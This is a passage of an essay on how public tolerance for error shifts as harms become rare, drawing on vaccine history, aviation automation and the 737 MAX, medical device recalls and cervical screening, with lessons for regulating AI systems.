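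Several checks suggest that the outbreaks caused the rise in vaccination. It did not begin before an outbreak, and vaccination against other diseases did not increase. An outbreak was also a poor predictor of whooping cough levels the following year, so parents were not simply responding to a lasting change in risk. Oster suggests that some parents treat the danger as zero until they hear of a case.

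This is the best evidence that forgetting has an effect, because reminding people partly reversed that effect. But the reminder was weak. Nearly three quarters of the unvaccinated children stayed unvaccinated after the largest outbreaks. Google searches for the disease rose for only a month or two, and outbreaks more than a year before a child started school had much smaller effects. The reminder also came at a convenient moment, when parents had to either vaccinate or get an exemption.

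Schaller, Schulkind and Shapiro (2017), in *The Effects of Perceived Disease Risk and Access Costs on Infant Immunization*, tested whether outbreaks during pregnancy or the first two months of life led more parents to get their babies the first whooping cough dose on time, defined as within 75 days of birth. The share of babies vaccinated on time rose by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points overall and by 3 to 3.4 points in poor families. It didn't rise measurably among white, better-off or college-educated families, the groups in which refusal over safety is most common.

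Babies in the responding families also got their polio vaccine on time more often, because doctors give it at the same visit. On-time vaccination did not increase for vaccines that needed a separate visit, and it fell in some disadvantaged groups. So the outbreaks seem to have persuaded parents to make one clinic visit sooner. However, Fierce Pharma's *Parents not always swayed to vaccinate children during disease outbreaks* reports that infant vaccination did not increase during a whooping cough epidemic in Washington state.

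### Early measles shots in Texas

A measles outbreak that began in west Texas in January 2025 had caused 762 cases by the time it ended on 18 August, according to *Characteristics of Patients Hospitalized with Measles During an Outbreak*. American children normally get their first vaccine dose at 12 months or later, but in March the CDC advised doses from six months for babies in the areas at risk.

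The health-data company Truveta analysed the medical records of nearly 83,000 Texan children under two. Babies under a year old received only 0.7% of first measles doses from 2020 until January 2025, but 20% in March and April 2025. AJMC (2025), a medical news outlet, reports that 8.7% of six-month-olds got the vaccine in April, about 32 times the rate in January 2024. April was the peak, and the outbreak began to slow in May.

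The official advice changed during the outbreak, which makes it hard to separate their effects. In 2019, when measles was spreading elsewhere and officials gave similar advice, early doses in Texas reached only 1.7% of the total. A nearby outbreak therefore seems to have mattered more than advice, although the 2019 advice may have reached fewer Texan parents.

A parent who asks for a vaccine six months early was probably going to vaccinate anyway. The Texas Tribune (2025) describes parents who wanted the shot as soon as their babies were old enough. The study also covered only children who saw a doctor regularly, while measles spread mostly in a close-knit rural community where many children were unvaccinated. The surge shows how strongly fear of disease affects willing parents, but it doesn't show that refusers changed their minds.

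### When the polio vaccine became the main danger

People have also become stricter about vaccines for good reasons. The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. It is cheap, easy to give and helps stop polio from spreading, but very occasionally the weakened virus regains its strength and paralyses someone. In the United States this happened about once for every 2.4 million doses, or to eight or nine people a year, far fewer than the more than 21,000 Americans polio paralysed in 1952.

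Americans last caught wild polio virus in the United States in 1979. Over the next twenty years, the oral vaccine caused nearly all the polio that arose in the country. An injected vaccine made from killed virus, which cannot cause polio, was also available. The CDC's advisers recommended a combination of the two in 1997 and the injected vaccine alone from January 2000. John Salamone, whose son had caught polio from the oral vaccine in 1990, campaigned for the change.

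The oral vaccine was no more dangerous in 2000 than in 1965, but its benefit had shrunk and a safer alternative existed. Those are the two conditions under which tightening is warranted. If anything, the change came late. The oral vaccine's stronger effect on transmission was a good reason to use it while polio was still circulating in Latin America, but the last wild case in the Americas occurred in 1991.

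Mark Miller and colleagues estimated in 1996 that the switch to the injected vaccine would cost about $3 million for each case of paralysis prevented. A rich country could afford that, but countries where wild polio still spread were right to keep the oral vaccine. The injected vaccine also does less to stop the virus from passing between people, and in 2022 a strain descended from oral vaccine used abroad paralysed an unvaccinated man in New York State.

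### RotaShield and the poorer countries

The withdrawal of RotaShield followed new evidence about the vaccine itself. American regulators approved it in August 1998 to protect babies against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception among vaccinated babies to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which Chen had described in the 1994 paper containing his model. In intussusception, part of the bowel slides into the next part and blocks it. The CDC suspended its recommendation in July and withdrew it in October, and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market.

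Researchers later estimated the risk at about 1 in 10,000 vaccinated babies. Giving RotaShield to all four million babies born in the United States each year would have caused about 400 cases of the complication, nearly all of them treatable. Rotavirus was putting about 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killing a few dozen. On these figures, the vaccine probably prevented more harm than it caused, even in the United States. But early estimates of the risk were higher, American hospitals could treat the diarrhoea, and officials feared that keeping RotaShield would damage trust in other vaccines.

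The vaccine's benefits outweighed its harms by a much wider margin in poor countries, where rotavirus killed more than 400,000 children a year. Suppose a million children are born in such a country each year, rotavirus kills 1 in 300 of them, and the vaccine prevents half of those deaths. The vaccine would save about 1,670 children and cause about 100 cases of intussusception. Even if every child with intussusception died for lack of surgery, the vaccine would save nearly 17 lives for each death it caused.

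The ethicist Charles Weijer made a similar argument in the British Medical Journal in 2000 for continuing trials in developing countries. One objection was that governments did not want to give their children a vaccine that the United States had judged too dangerous for its own. Another was that researchers didn't know how well RotaShield would work in malnourished children, or how often the complication would occur in those countries.

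Two safer successors to RotaShield reached the market between 2004 and 2006, after trials with more than 60,000 babies each, and WHO recommended rotavirus vaccines for all countries in 2009. Withdrawing RotaShield was defensible in the United States but quite possibly a disaster elsewhere. More than two million children died of rotavirus in the six years after the withdrawal. Most of them would never have received RotaShield, since new vaccines reached poor countries slowly, but if it had reached one in twenty of them and worked half the time, it would have saved about 65,000.

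### Complacency, distrust and access

Vaccine researchers use "complacency" to mean low motivation to vaccinate because the disease seems to pose little threat. They distinguish it from confidence, which is trust in vaccines and the people who provide them. Tightening through forgetting should show up mainly as complacency.

A 2015 survey of 65,819 people in 67 countries asked separately whether vaccines are important and whether they are safe. In *Vaccination at a crossroad*, Schapira and Roberts report that 15.8% of Europeans doubted that vaccines were safe and 7.7% doubted that they were important. In South-East Asia the figures were 4.4% and 2.3%. In every region, more people agreed that vaccines were important than that they were safe, so distrust looks like a larger problem than complacency. But the question about importance measures complacency only roughly, because a father might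 call vaccines important and still think his own daughter is in no danger from the diseases they prevent.

The psychologist Cornelia Betsch and her colleagues published a more exact questionnaire in 2018. It measures confidence, complacency, practical obstacles, how much people weigh up risks, and concern for others. One question is whether vaccination is unnecessary because the diseases are no longer common, which comes close to measuring forgetting. But people who distrust vaccines also tend to play down the diseases, so a high complacency score may reflect an excuse they found after deciding to refuse.

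American paediatricians saw some growth in complacency. *Vaccine confidence* cites the American Academy of Pediatrics' finding that parents were nearly twice as likely to turn down at least one vaccine in 2013 as in 2006. The share of paediatricians who said parents refused because they thought vaccines unnecessary rose from 63% to 73%. These are doctors' impressions of parents. The diseases were already rare in 2006, so the change may have come from memory of them still fading, or from parents reading more criticism of vaccines online.

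False beliefs about harm are a strong rival explanation for vaccine refusal. *The 2025 United States Measles Crisis* reports that fear of autism is still the most common reason American parents give for refusing the measles vaccine, although studies of more than a million children have found no link. In England, uptake fell from 91.8% before the 1998 autism scare to 79.9% in 2004, according to *The impact of a vaccine scare on parental views*. Opposition to vaccines can also begin long before a disease becomes rare. *The pertussis vaccine controversy in Great Britain, 1974-1986* (2003) traces the British whooping cough scare to a movement that began with nineteenth-century compulsory vaccination laws.

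Politics can cause the same decline. When Russians turned against Soviet institutions during Perestroika, vaccination against diphtheria and whooping cough fell by 30%, and both diseases returned. Doctors interviewed for *Building on Vaccine Confidence in the Aftermath of the Pandemic* thought that distrust of COVID-19 vaccines had spread to other vaccines, including those for children. Some parents face practical obstacles, such as the cost of a trip to the clinic. In Schaller and colleagues' data, 82% of American babies above the poverty line got their first whooping cough dose on time, compared with 71% of those below it.

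The rarity of a disease probably matters mainly because it makes a vaccine scare more damaging. In 1955 a badly made polio vaccine paralysed about 200 American children and killed 10, according to *Vaccine confidence in China after the Changsheng vaccine incident*. The harm was far better proven than in the 36 British cases, but the government tightened its controls, and parents, who were terrified of polio, kept vaccinating. Two cases can't settle the matter, since Americans in 1955 also trusted their government more. But distrust alone doesn't easily explain why Oster's outbreaks led parents to vaccinate, since the outbreaks did nothing to make vaccines safer.

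### Measles and American policy since 2025

The United States had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in over thirty years. In January 2026, an outbreak in South Carolina grew larger than the 2025 outbreak in Texas. In the 2023–24 school year, 92.7% of American kindergartners had been vaccinated against measles, below the roughly 95% needed to stop its spread. The European Union and its closest neighbours recorded 35,212 cases in 2024, nearly nine times as many as the year before.

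Chen's model predicts that confidence should recover at this point, but federal support for vaccines weakened. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. In January 2026 the government announced that it would recommend vaccinating every child against 11 diseases instead of 17. The new list kept measles but dropped rotavirus. The American Academy of Pediatrics kept recommending the dropped vaccines and challenged the changes in court.

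Officials pointed to Denmark, which recommends fewer vaccines. Rotavirus seldom killed in rich countries even before there was a vaccine, so someone could reach the same judgement without having forgotten the disease. But the baseline for the decision should be the 50,000 hospital stays a year before vaccination, not the much smaller number since. The model also assumes that officials defend the programme while the public wavers, but officials can turn against a vaccine themselves, as they did in Sweden in 1979 and the United States in 2026.

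In August 2026 a four-year-old girl died of diphtheria in Palermo, the first such death in Italy in more than thirty years. Tavares (2026) writes in *Protecting vaccine confidence* that her parents reportedly believed a vaccine had caused a relative's autism, but argues that blaming parents alone is an incomplete explanation. An emergency department had first sent the girl home with a diagnosis of tonsillitis. Few Italian doctors working today can have seen diphtheria, so its rarity may have affected doctors' judgment as well as parents'.

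### Lessons for AI, and their limits

Any AI system that everyone uses could face a scare much like the British one. If the prescription checker in the invented pharmacy case reviews every prescription, every patient with a drug reaction will have taken pills that it approved, including patients whose reaction no checker could have predicted. Critics could then collect cases as the doctors of 1974 did. To tell coincidence from fault, investigators need to know how often the same reactions occur without the system, which nobody can observe once every pharmacy has it.

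When measles returns, it also reminds people why the vaccine matters, because doctors must report cases and newspapers write about them. Pharmacists' mistakes are scattered and often unrecorded, so if the country switched its checker off, 300 extra errors a year might attract less attention than one measles outbreak. Even large outbreaks persuaded only about a quarter of the families who had not vaccinated to do so. A week-long breakdown of the checker could help if someone counted the errors, because the public would then have a small, recent measure of what it prevents.

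The polio switch suggests that a regulator should reconsider an AI system when its surroundings change, even if the system performs as well as ever. RotaShield is a warning for companies that sell one product worldwide. A program that reads X-rays might miss too much for a city with plenty of radiologists and still be the best reader available to a rural clinic with none. If the company withdraws it everywhere because of complaints from the city, the clinic's patients lose the best reader they had.

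We can't use the vaccine record to predict how quickly, or by how much, tolerance for AI error will change. Vaccination means injecting a healthy child, often under legal pressure, and organised opposition to it is about two hundred years old. The whole-cell whooping cough vaccine also stayed much the same for decades, so people had time to forget the disease before the vaccine was replaced. Developers replace AI models within months, so people may compare each model with its predecessor long before they forget the human work it took over.

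## Aviation automation as crashes became rare

Aviation is a closer parallel to AI than vaccination is, because its automation took over work people used to do. Manufacturers have counted jet accidents since the 1950s, so the record covers the years before most of the automation arrived.

### What the automation prevents

In the early jet age, crews often flew working aircraft into the ground without realising it, usually in cloud or at night. From the mid-1970s, American airlines had to install ground-proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when the ground is approaching too fast. These systems measure height with a downward radio beam, so they give little notice of a steep mountainside. Newer systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map and can alert crews to a mountain still some way ahead.

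Collision-avoidance equipment queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are at risk of colliding, it directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. In 2002, a Russian crew over southern Germany followed a controller's instruction to descend while their equipment was directing them to climb. Their plane hit a cargo jet whose crew was descending as its equipment had directed, and 71 people died.

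Flight-envelope protection is software that stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking it too steeply. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The protection is used on fly-by-wire aircraft, where the pilot's control inputs go to computers instead of directly to the control surfaces, and the computers limit excessive commands.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 36 accidents in 2025. In two of them, an aircraft responded to a collision warning while cruising, and one person suffered a serious injury. There is no comparable list of the collisions that such warnings prevented.

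### Accident rates by generation of aircraft

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) sorts passenger and cargo jets into four generations.

| Generation | In service from | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft lost per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttle | 1.11 | 3.24 |
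| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warning | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Each rate is a ten-year average. The rates for the two older generations date from when they last made more than a million flights a year, around 1981 and 2008. The rates for the two newer generations cover 2016 to 2025. The fall from 2.45 to 0.04 therefore compares the 1970s with the present, and much besides the cockpit changed in between. Airbus itself attributes part of the fall to regulation, training and safety culture.

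The third and fourth generations flew in the same years, which makes them easier to compare. The third's fatal accident rate was more than three times the fourth's, but newer jets tend to fly for richer airlines and from better-equipped airports. The last column is also biased, because damage that is worth repairing on a new aircraft can be enough to write off an old one.

Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. It puts the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation, which is technically fair because the MAX lacks full fly-by-wire controls, but two crashes caused by faulty automation then count against the less automated group. The statistics also leave out the Boeing 787 that crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. If each generation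 made about 140 million flights in the decade, moving the two MAX crashes to the fourth generation and adding the Ahmedabad crash would raise the fourth generation's rate to about 0.06 and lower the third's to about 0.13, so the newer aircraft would still be about twice as safe.

Comparing types of accident gives better evidence that the automation itself helped. Loss-of-control crashes, which envelope protection is meant to prevent, were 91% rarer in fourth-generation aircraft than in third-generation ones, while accidents in which an aircraft ran off the runway were only 60% rarer. If better airlines, airports and training account for the whole 60%, and reduced loss-of-control crashes equally, they would have cut 100 such crashes to 40, and envelope protection would have cut the 40 to 9. This estimate is rough, but better training alone can't easily explain why one kind of accident fell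 so much further than another.

Over the past twenty years, the share of flights with terrain warning equipment rose from 68% to 99%, and the rate of fatal crashes into terrain fell by 94%.

### One failure in a billion hours

Designers of large passenger aircraft must show that any failure likely to kill several people is "extremely improbable". In calculations, that means at most about one occurrence in a billion flight hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight.

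*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the one-in-a-billion figure to the supersonic airliner Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours. They estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these accidents, or one in 10 million hours, and wanted Concorde's systems to do no worse. Adding up the probability of every possible hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion hours.

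*AMJ 25.1309*, an older European advisory text, starts from the same accident rate as the FAA. But *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. On those figures, system failures caused about four accidents per 10 million hours, so a target of one per 10 million hours required roughly a fourfold improvement. On the FAA's figures, the target only kept accidents from system failures at the level people already lived with, as Chauncey Starr's method would.

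The computer scientist John Rushby, quoted in leepike (2010), offers a third explanation for the one-in-a-billion figure. If an airliner type has 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet flies about 10 million hours. With 100 possible catastrophic failures, each must be rarer than about one in a billion hours for none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime.

The FAA has not changed the number since the 1970s, although aviation has grown greatly. The world's jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing. The old target of one system-caused catastrophe per 10 million hours would allow nearly eight a year at that level of flying. Boeing counts only 31 fatal accidents from all causes in the ten years to 2025. The FAA says that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate, and that it has kept the number because safety in service remains acceptable.

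Aviation's limit for each kind of catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. Koopman (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, calls this a legacy number that might be 10 to 100 times too permissive for modern fleets. By Rushby's arithmetic, a popular type with 5,000 aircraft instead of 100 will fly about 500 million hours in total. A failure exactly at the limit would then have about a 40% chance of happening at least once, and the type could have a hundred different failures like this. Ladkin (2024), replying to Koopman, says the number came from about three decades of experience after the Second World War.

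The standard has nevertheless become stricter in other ways. The FAA defines an "extremely improbable" failure in words as one that nobody expects during the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type, which becomes harder to achieve as fleets grow. A newer rule covers pairs of failures that would be catastrophic together, where one can stay hidden for more than one flight. The hidden failure must have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and the other must happen no more than about once in 100,000 hours. Regulators have also always required that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

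Automatic landing helped bring such probabilities into regulation. Vincent writes that in the early 1960s these systems had too many connections for the traditional rules, which told designers exactly how to build each part. When hardly anyone had used automatic landing, British regulators already wanted no more than one fatal accident in 10 million landings, roughly ten times better than the record of human pilots.

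Current European rules for landing systems depend on what happens when the equipment fails. One kind of system switches itself off and leaves the pilot to land or climb away. *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), allows it to lose control capability near the ground once in a thousand approaches. The other kind can complete the landing after a first fault, and its total loss below a set height must be "extremely remote", which in the FAA's terms means less than about once in 10 million flight hours. The looser limit is safe only because a pilot can take over. If pilots fail to cope with one such handover in 10,000, there will be one accident in 10 million approaches.

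### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, making the readings wrong for about a minute. The autopilot switched off, and the computers dropped their protection against stalling because they no longer had reliable data. One pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never understood what had happened. The stall warning added to the confusion because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept, then started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

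Other crews had met the same icing and flown on safely. European regulators knew of the problem but did not order airlines to replace the probes until three months after the crash. NASA had made a similar mistake with the space shuttle's seals. The investigators called for pilots to get more practice flying by hand at high altitude. Regulators did not ground the A330, and airlines kept buying it.

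The Air France pilots seem to have lost a skill to automation, but it may have been the ability to diagnose problems rather than to handle the controls. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had mostly held up, but they had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without the usual display. The Air France crew likewise failed to work out what was wrong.

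Airbus reports no fatal loss-of-control accident in a fourth-generation aircraft in the past decade. That decade began in 2016, after this crash and the similar loss of an AirAsia A320 in 2014. The 91% reduction covers the whole period, including both crashes.

### The two 737 MAX crashes

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which in some conditions tended to push the nose up. To make the aircraft handle like older 737s, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor was faulty, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

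Investigators found that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without properly reassessing the danger, and had left it out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying. An FAA analysis, which a congressional committee later made public, estimated that without a repair there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash. European regulators followed a day later and the FAA a day after that. U.S. airlines could not fly it for 20 months.

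The accident figures support the grounding. The MAX was making about 8,600 flights a week when it was grounded, after 94 weeks in service. Because the fleet had been growing, it cannot have made more than about 810,000 flights in total. Two crashes in that many flights is a rate of at least 2.5 per million flights, as bad as the first generation of jets. If the MAX had been as safe as other third-generation aircraft, the chance of two or more crashes would have been about 1 in 170.

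The statistics were much less clear after the Lion Air crash alone, because an ordinary third-generation aircraft would have had up to a 9% chance of at least one crash in that many flights. The evidence of how the aircraft had crashed was a better reason to act at that point. An AI developer could face the same problem after a single serious failure, when the error rate is still uncertain but the cause is already known.

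Grounding the MAX also sacrificed little safety. The plane made less than 2% of the world's jet flights, and airlines could put many of its passengers on older aircraft without the fault. The equivalent in the invented pharmacy case would be withdrawing a faulty checker when a better one was already installed next to it.

The grounding was therefore a justified response to a dangerous and partly concealed defect, not a sign of growing intolerance. Regulators could condemn the MAX under a decades-old ban on catastrophic single failures, because the failure of one sensor could destroy the plane. Congress then required manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly, and the FAA put this into its 2024 guidance. This was also justified, because regulators had learned that a manufacturer might withhold information they needed.

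Public opinion was slower to recover. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in December 2020, more than half of American adults said they would be unlikely to fly on a MAX after hearing about its safety problems. But Boeing reports two fatal losses for the MAX, a rate of about 0.27 per million departures, which implies more than 7 million departures by the end of 2025. At least 6 million of them came after the grounding, without another fatal crash. Many people who said they were unlikely to fly on a MAX must have done so, perhaps without knowing.

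The MCAS crashes also expose a weakness in a recent proposal for AI. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to set an acceptable probability of failure, as aviation does, and test AI systems against it. They note that no recorded airliner crash has come from a failure of software certified under aviation's DO-178 standard. MCAS worked as specified, but the specification was dangerous, and 346 people died. Regulators who copied aviation's threshold would still have to check that developers were measuring the right failures.

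### Whether passengers stay away

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. It was the first major American airline crash in almost 16 years. The jet's collision-avoidance equipment had alerted its crew to the other aircraft but gave no instruction to climb or descend, because it withholds such instructions near the ground, where a sudden dive could be fatal.

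In a poll the following month by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans considered air travel very or somewhat safe, down from 71% a year earlier, and about 20% considered it unsafe, up from 12%. Each poll had a margin of error of around 4 points, so these changes were only slightly larger than chance might produce. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, since investigators soon reported 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in just over three years.

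In March, American Airlines and Delta both cut their financial forecasts, blaming weak demand partly on the crash and partly on economic worries. By summer, any effect on total traffic had disappeared. On 22 June, ten days after the Ahmedabad crash, American airports screened about 3.1 million passengers, then a record. But Indian tour operators reported that bookings with Air India, the airline involved, had fallen by about a fifth. Airbus counts about 4% more flights worldwide in 2025 than in 2024.

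*IATA Safety Report 2025* (newmobility.news, 2026) gives figures from the airlines' trade association showing that accidents fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights while deaths rose from 244 to 394. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) puts the average for the previous five years at 173 deaths a year among passengers and crew. The Washington and Ahmedabad crashes account for the rise in deaths, and people who followed the news could easily have thought that flying was becoming more dangerous.

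The 1979 crash of an American Airlines DC-10 in Chicago, which killed 273 people, followed the same course. The FAA grounded the type for more than a month, but the researchers Arnold Barnett and Anthony LoFaso later found little sign of a lasting shift of passengers away from the DC-10. After peacetime accidents like these, confidence falls by several points and demand may weaken for some months, but most people continue to fly.

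### Road deaths after September 2001

The hijackings of 11 September 2001 had a much larger effect. American air traffic took nearly three years to recover. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer asked in a 2004 paper whether people who avoided flying had died on the roads instead. He compared fatal road crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months of the five previous years, and estimated about 350 extra deaths, more than the number of people who died on board the four hijacked aircraft. In 2006 he extended the estimate to about 1,500 deaths over twelve months.

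The estimate depends on the assumption that road deaths would otherwise have followed the earlier average. In 2009, Jenny Su and her colleagues challenged the explanation that people had driven more. They found that miles driven had not risen unusually across the country, and that fatal crashes had risen mainly in the Northeast, where charges for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs had also increased. Stress among people living near the attacks could have made them drive worse without making them drive more.

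But the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, using a different method, estimated in the same year that as many as 2,300 road deaths might be due to the attacks. In 2012 Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier found that fatal crashes had risen more in states where driving had increased more. The total remains uncertain, but some of the travellers who switched to driving almost certainly died as a result.

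Blalock and his colleagues also found that stricter baggage screening at the end of 2002 reduced passenger numbers by about 6%, and estimated that this led to more than 100 extra road deaths in three months. If they are right, a safety measure caused deaths by making flying, the safer way to travel, less convenient.

### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot could fly alone during the cruise of a long flight while the other rests. In 2025 EASA published research on this idea and on flying the whole trip with one pilot. It concluded that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that a reduced crew would be as safe as two pilots. The researchers were concerned about a pilot falling ill or asleep, the time a resting colleague needs to become fully alert, the loss of a second person to catch mistakes, and toilet breaks.

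Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours. If both pilots are alert, the other lands the aircraft. If the other is asleep, the new automation and the sleeping pilot together must fail in no more than one in a thousand such emergencies to keep the resulting risk of a crash to one in a billion flight hours. A second alert pilot also guards against dangers other than illness.

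The baseline for crew size has moved. Until the 1980s many airliners carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, and American pilots' unions fought the change to two. A presidential task force decided in 1981 that two were enough. Regulators now compare a single-pilot proposal with two pilots in the same modern aircraft, because that is what passengers would lose, rather than with the three-person crews of 1980, which might have been less safe than one pilot with modern automation. The main benefit of a smaller crew is lower cost, so EASA's caution does not obviously prevent a safety gain, whereas a long delay to safer driverless cars would.

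### Stricter demands and fuller aircraft

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, observed in the 1990s that the public expected ever more safety from airlines, although the accident rate had improved only slightly in twenty years. Air travel was growing by about 5% a year, which doubles traffic in 14 years, so at a constant accident rate the number of crashes in the news would double too. If jets still had the fatal accident rate of the first generation, the 35.2 million flights of 2025 would have led to 86 fatal accidents, or about one every four days.

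People may therefore demand a lower crash rate because they notice the number of crashes, even if they remember how high the rate used to be. This is a poor reason for a single passenger, because the danger of each flight has not changed, but a better one for a government responsible for the total number of deaths.

Forgetting is also a weak explanation because there is no popular movement to remove terrain warnings or envelope protection from aircraft, even though few passengers now remember the 1970s. Passengers also can't choose a less automated cockpit the way parents can refuse a vaccine. They can only choose whether to fly, and there is hardly an alternative for crossing an ocean. Asking the authorities for stricter rules is easy by comparison.

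Regulators usually applied the stricter rules to new designs and ordered repairs to aircraft already in service, so people could keep flying while standards rose. Airlines reached the level of safety that most Australians in Noetel's survey expect of AI through decades of flying aircraft that fell far short of it. In 2025, third-generation jets still made 41% of flights, though their fatal accident rate was more than three times that of the newest generation.

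## Medical devices and screening programmes

When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, airlines could put many of its passengers on other aircraft. Replacing a faulty heart implant, however, requires an operation that may do more harm than the fault.

### Defibrillators that might fail

An implantable defibrillator is a battery-powered unit that sits under the skin of the chest and connects to the heart through a wire called a lead. If the heart falls into a deadly rhythm, the unit delivers a shock. In a trial of 2,521 people with heart failure, published in January 2005, defibrillators prevented about 7 deaths per 100 patients over five years. Some of these patients know what the device did for them because they felt the shock.

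Two months later Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student, died on a cycling trip in Utah when his defibrillator short-circuited. The manufacturer, Guidant, had known about the flaw since 2002 and corrected it in new units without telling doctors. It told them in May 2005, when the New York Times was about to publish the story. By then Guidant had heard of fewer than 30 failures among about 26,000 devices, or roughly one in a thousand.

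Patients whose defibrillators were under a safety warning had to decide with their doctors whether to replace a device that would probably work. Paul Gould and Andrew Krahn followed 2,915 such patients at 17 Canadian centres, with devices from Guidant and other companies. Doctors replaced the devices of 533 patients. Within about three months, 31 of the 533 needed another operation because of complications, and two died after infections. Among all 2,915 patients, the faults described in the warnings caused three malfunctions, none of which did any harm.

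At those rates, replacing 1,000 devices leads to 58 further operations and about four deaths, while leaving 1,000 Guidant units in place leads to about one reported failure. The true number of failures was probably higher, because doctors seldom examine the implant when a heart patient dies suddenly. The death rate is also unreliable because it is based on only two deaths. Replacement could therefore have been right for a patient whose heart had already needed several shocks, but was probably wrong for most others.

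Much of the anger at Guidant was about secrecy. A patient can accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure and still object to the company hiding it. Guidant agreed in 2010 to plead guilty to criminal charges over its reports to the US Food and Drug Administration and to pay $296 million.

Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead was a harder case because it failed much more often. Its thin wire could crack, and the patient might then get painful shocks for no reason, or no shock when they needed one. Medtronic stopped selling it in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000. In a letter to doctors, Medtronic (2007) advised against removing working leads except in unusual cases, because removal can tear the heart or a vein.

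Canadian doctors' experience supported that advice. Relias Media's *Management of Recalled ICD Leads* reports 68 complications among 469 patients who had their Fidelis leads revised (14.5%). The rate was about 20% when surgeons took the old lead out and 9% when they left it in place beside a new one. Skill made a large difference, as surgeons at five busy American centres removed about 350 of the leads with no deaths or major complications, according to Cardiovascular Business' *JACC*.

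As the leads aged, the case for replacing them grew stronger. Relias Media's *Pacemaker Lead Recall* describes an estimate that 23% of leads still working after five years would fail in the next five. Suppose 1,000 patients have such a lead. At the Canadian complication rate, replacing all the leads would cause 145 complications. Waiting would mean 230 failures and about 33 complications from replacing the failed leads. Waiting is therefore better only if the 230 failures do less harm than the 112 complications it avoids. The researchers advised doctors to consider a new lead when the patient's battery unit next needed changing. The surgeon has to open the chest pocket then anyway, so the extra risk is smaller.

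In 13,144 American operations to replace the battery unit of a patient with a working Fidelis or similar recalled lead, surgeons kept using the old lead about 94% of the time. The Fidelis lead does not seem to have increased deaths. *Impact of implanted recalled sprint Fidelis lead on patient mortality* (2011) found no significant difference in death rates between patients with a Fidelis lead and patients with an older Medtronic lead.

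In these cases people judged a device against the danger of replacing it, rather than against a device that never fails. They could do this without remembering life before defibrillators, because a surgeon could explain the danger of the replacement surgery to each patient.

### Missed cancers in Ireland

A woman treated after cervical screening cannot know whether the treatment prevented a cancer. Ireland's CervicalCheck programme began in 2008, and until 2020 laboratory staff examined smears of cells from the cervix for changes that might turn into cancer, so that doctors could treat them first. According to the Health Service Executive's *CervicalCheck Programme Report September 2017-March 2020*, the programme had found 64,110 cases of high-grade changes and 1,786 cancers by 2020. Most high-grade changes never become cancer, but if one in ten would have, treatment prevented about 6,400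 cancers.

In April 2018 Vicky Phelan, who was dying of cervical cancer after the programme gave her a false all-clear, settled a lawsuit against an American laboratory. The HSE then confirmed that reviewers had revised the screening results of 206 women who had developed cancer after being tested. Most of them had not known about the review.

The Irish government asked Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists to re-examine the screening slides of women with cervical cancer who agreed to take part. Its experts disagreed with the original result for 308 of 1,034 women. According to The Irish Times' *CervicalCheck review*, the programme had missed a chance to prevent the cancer or find it earlier in about half of those cases, and 12 of the women had died.

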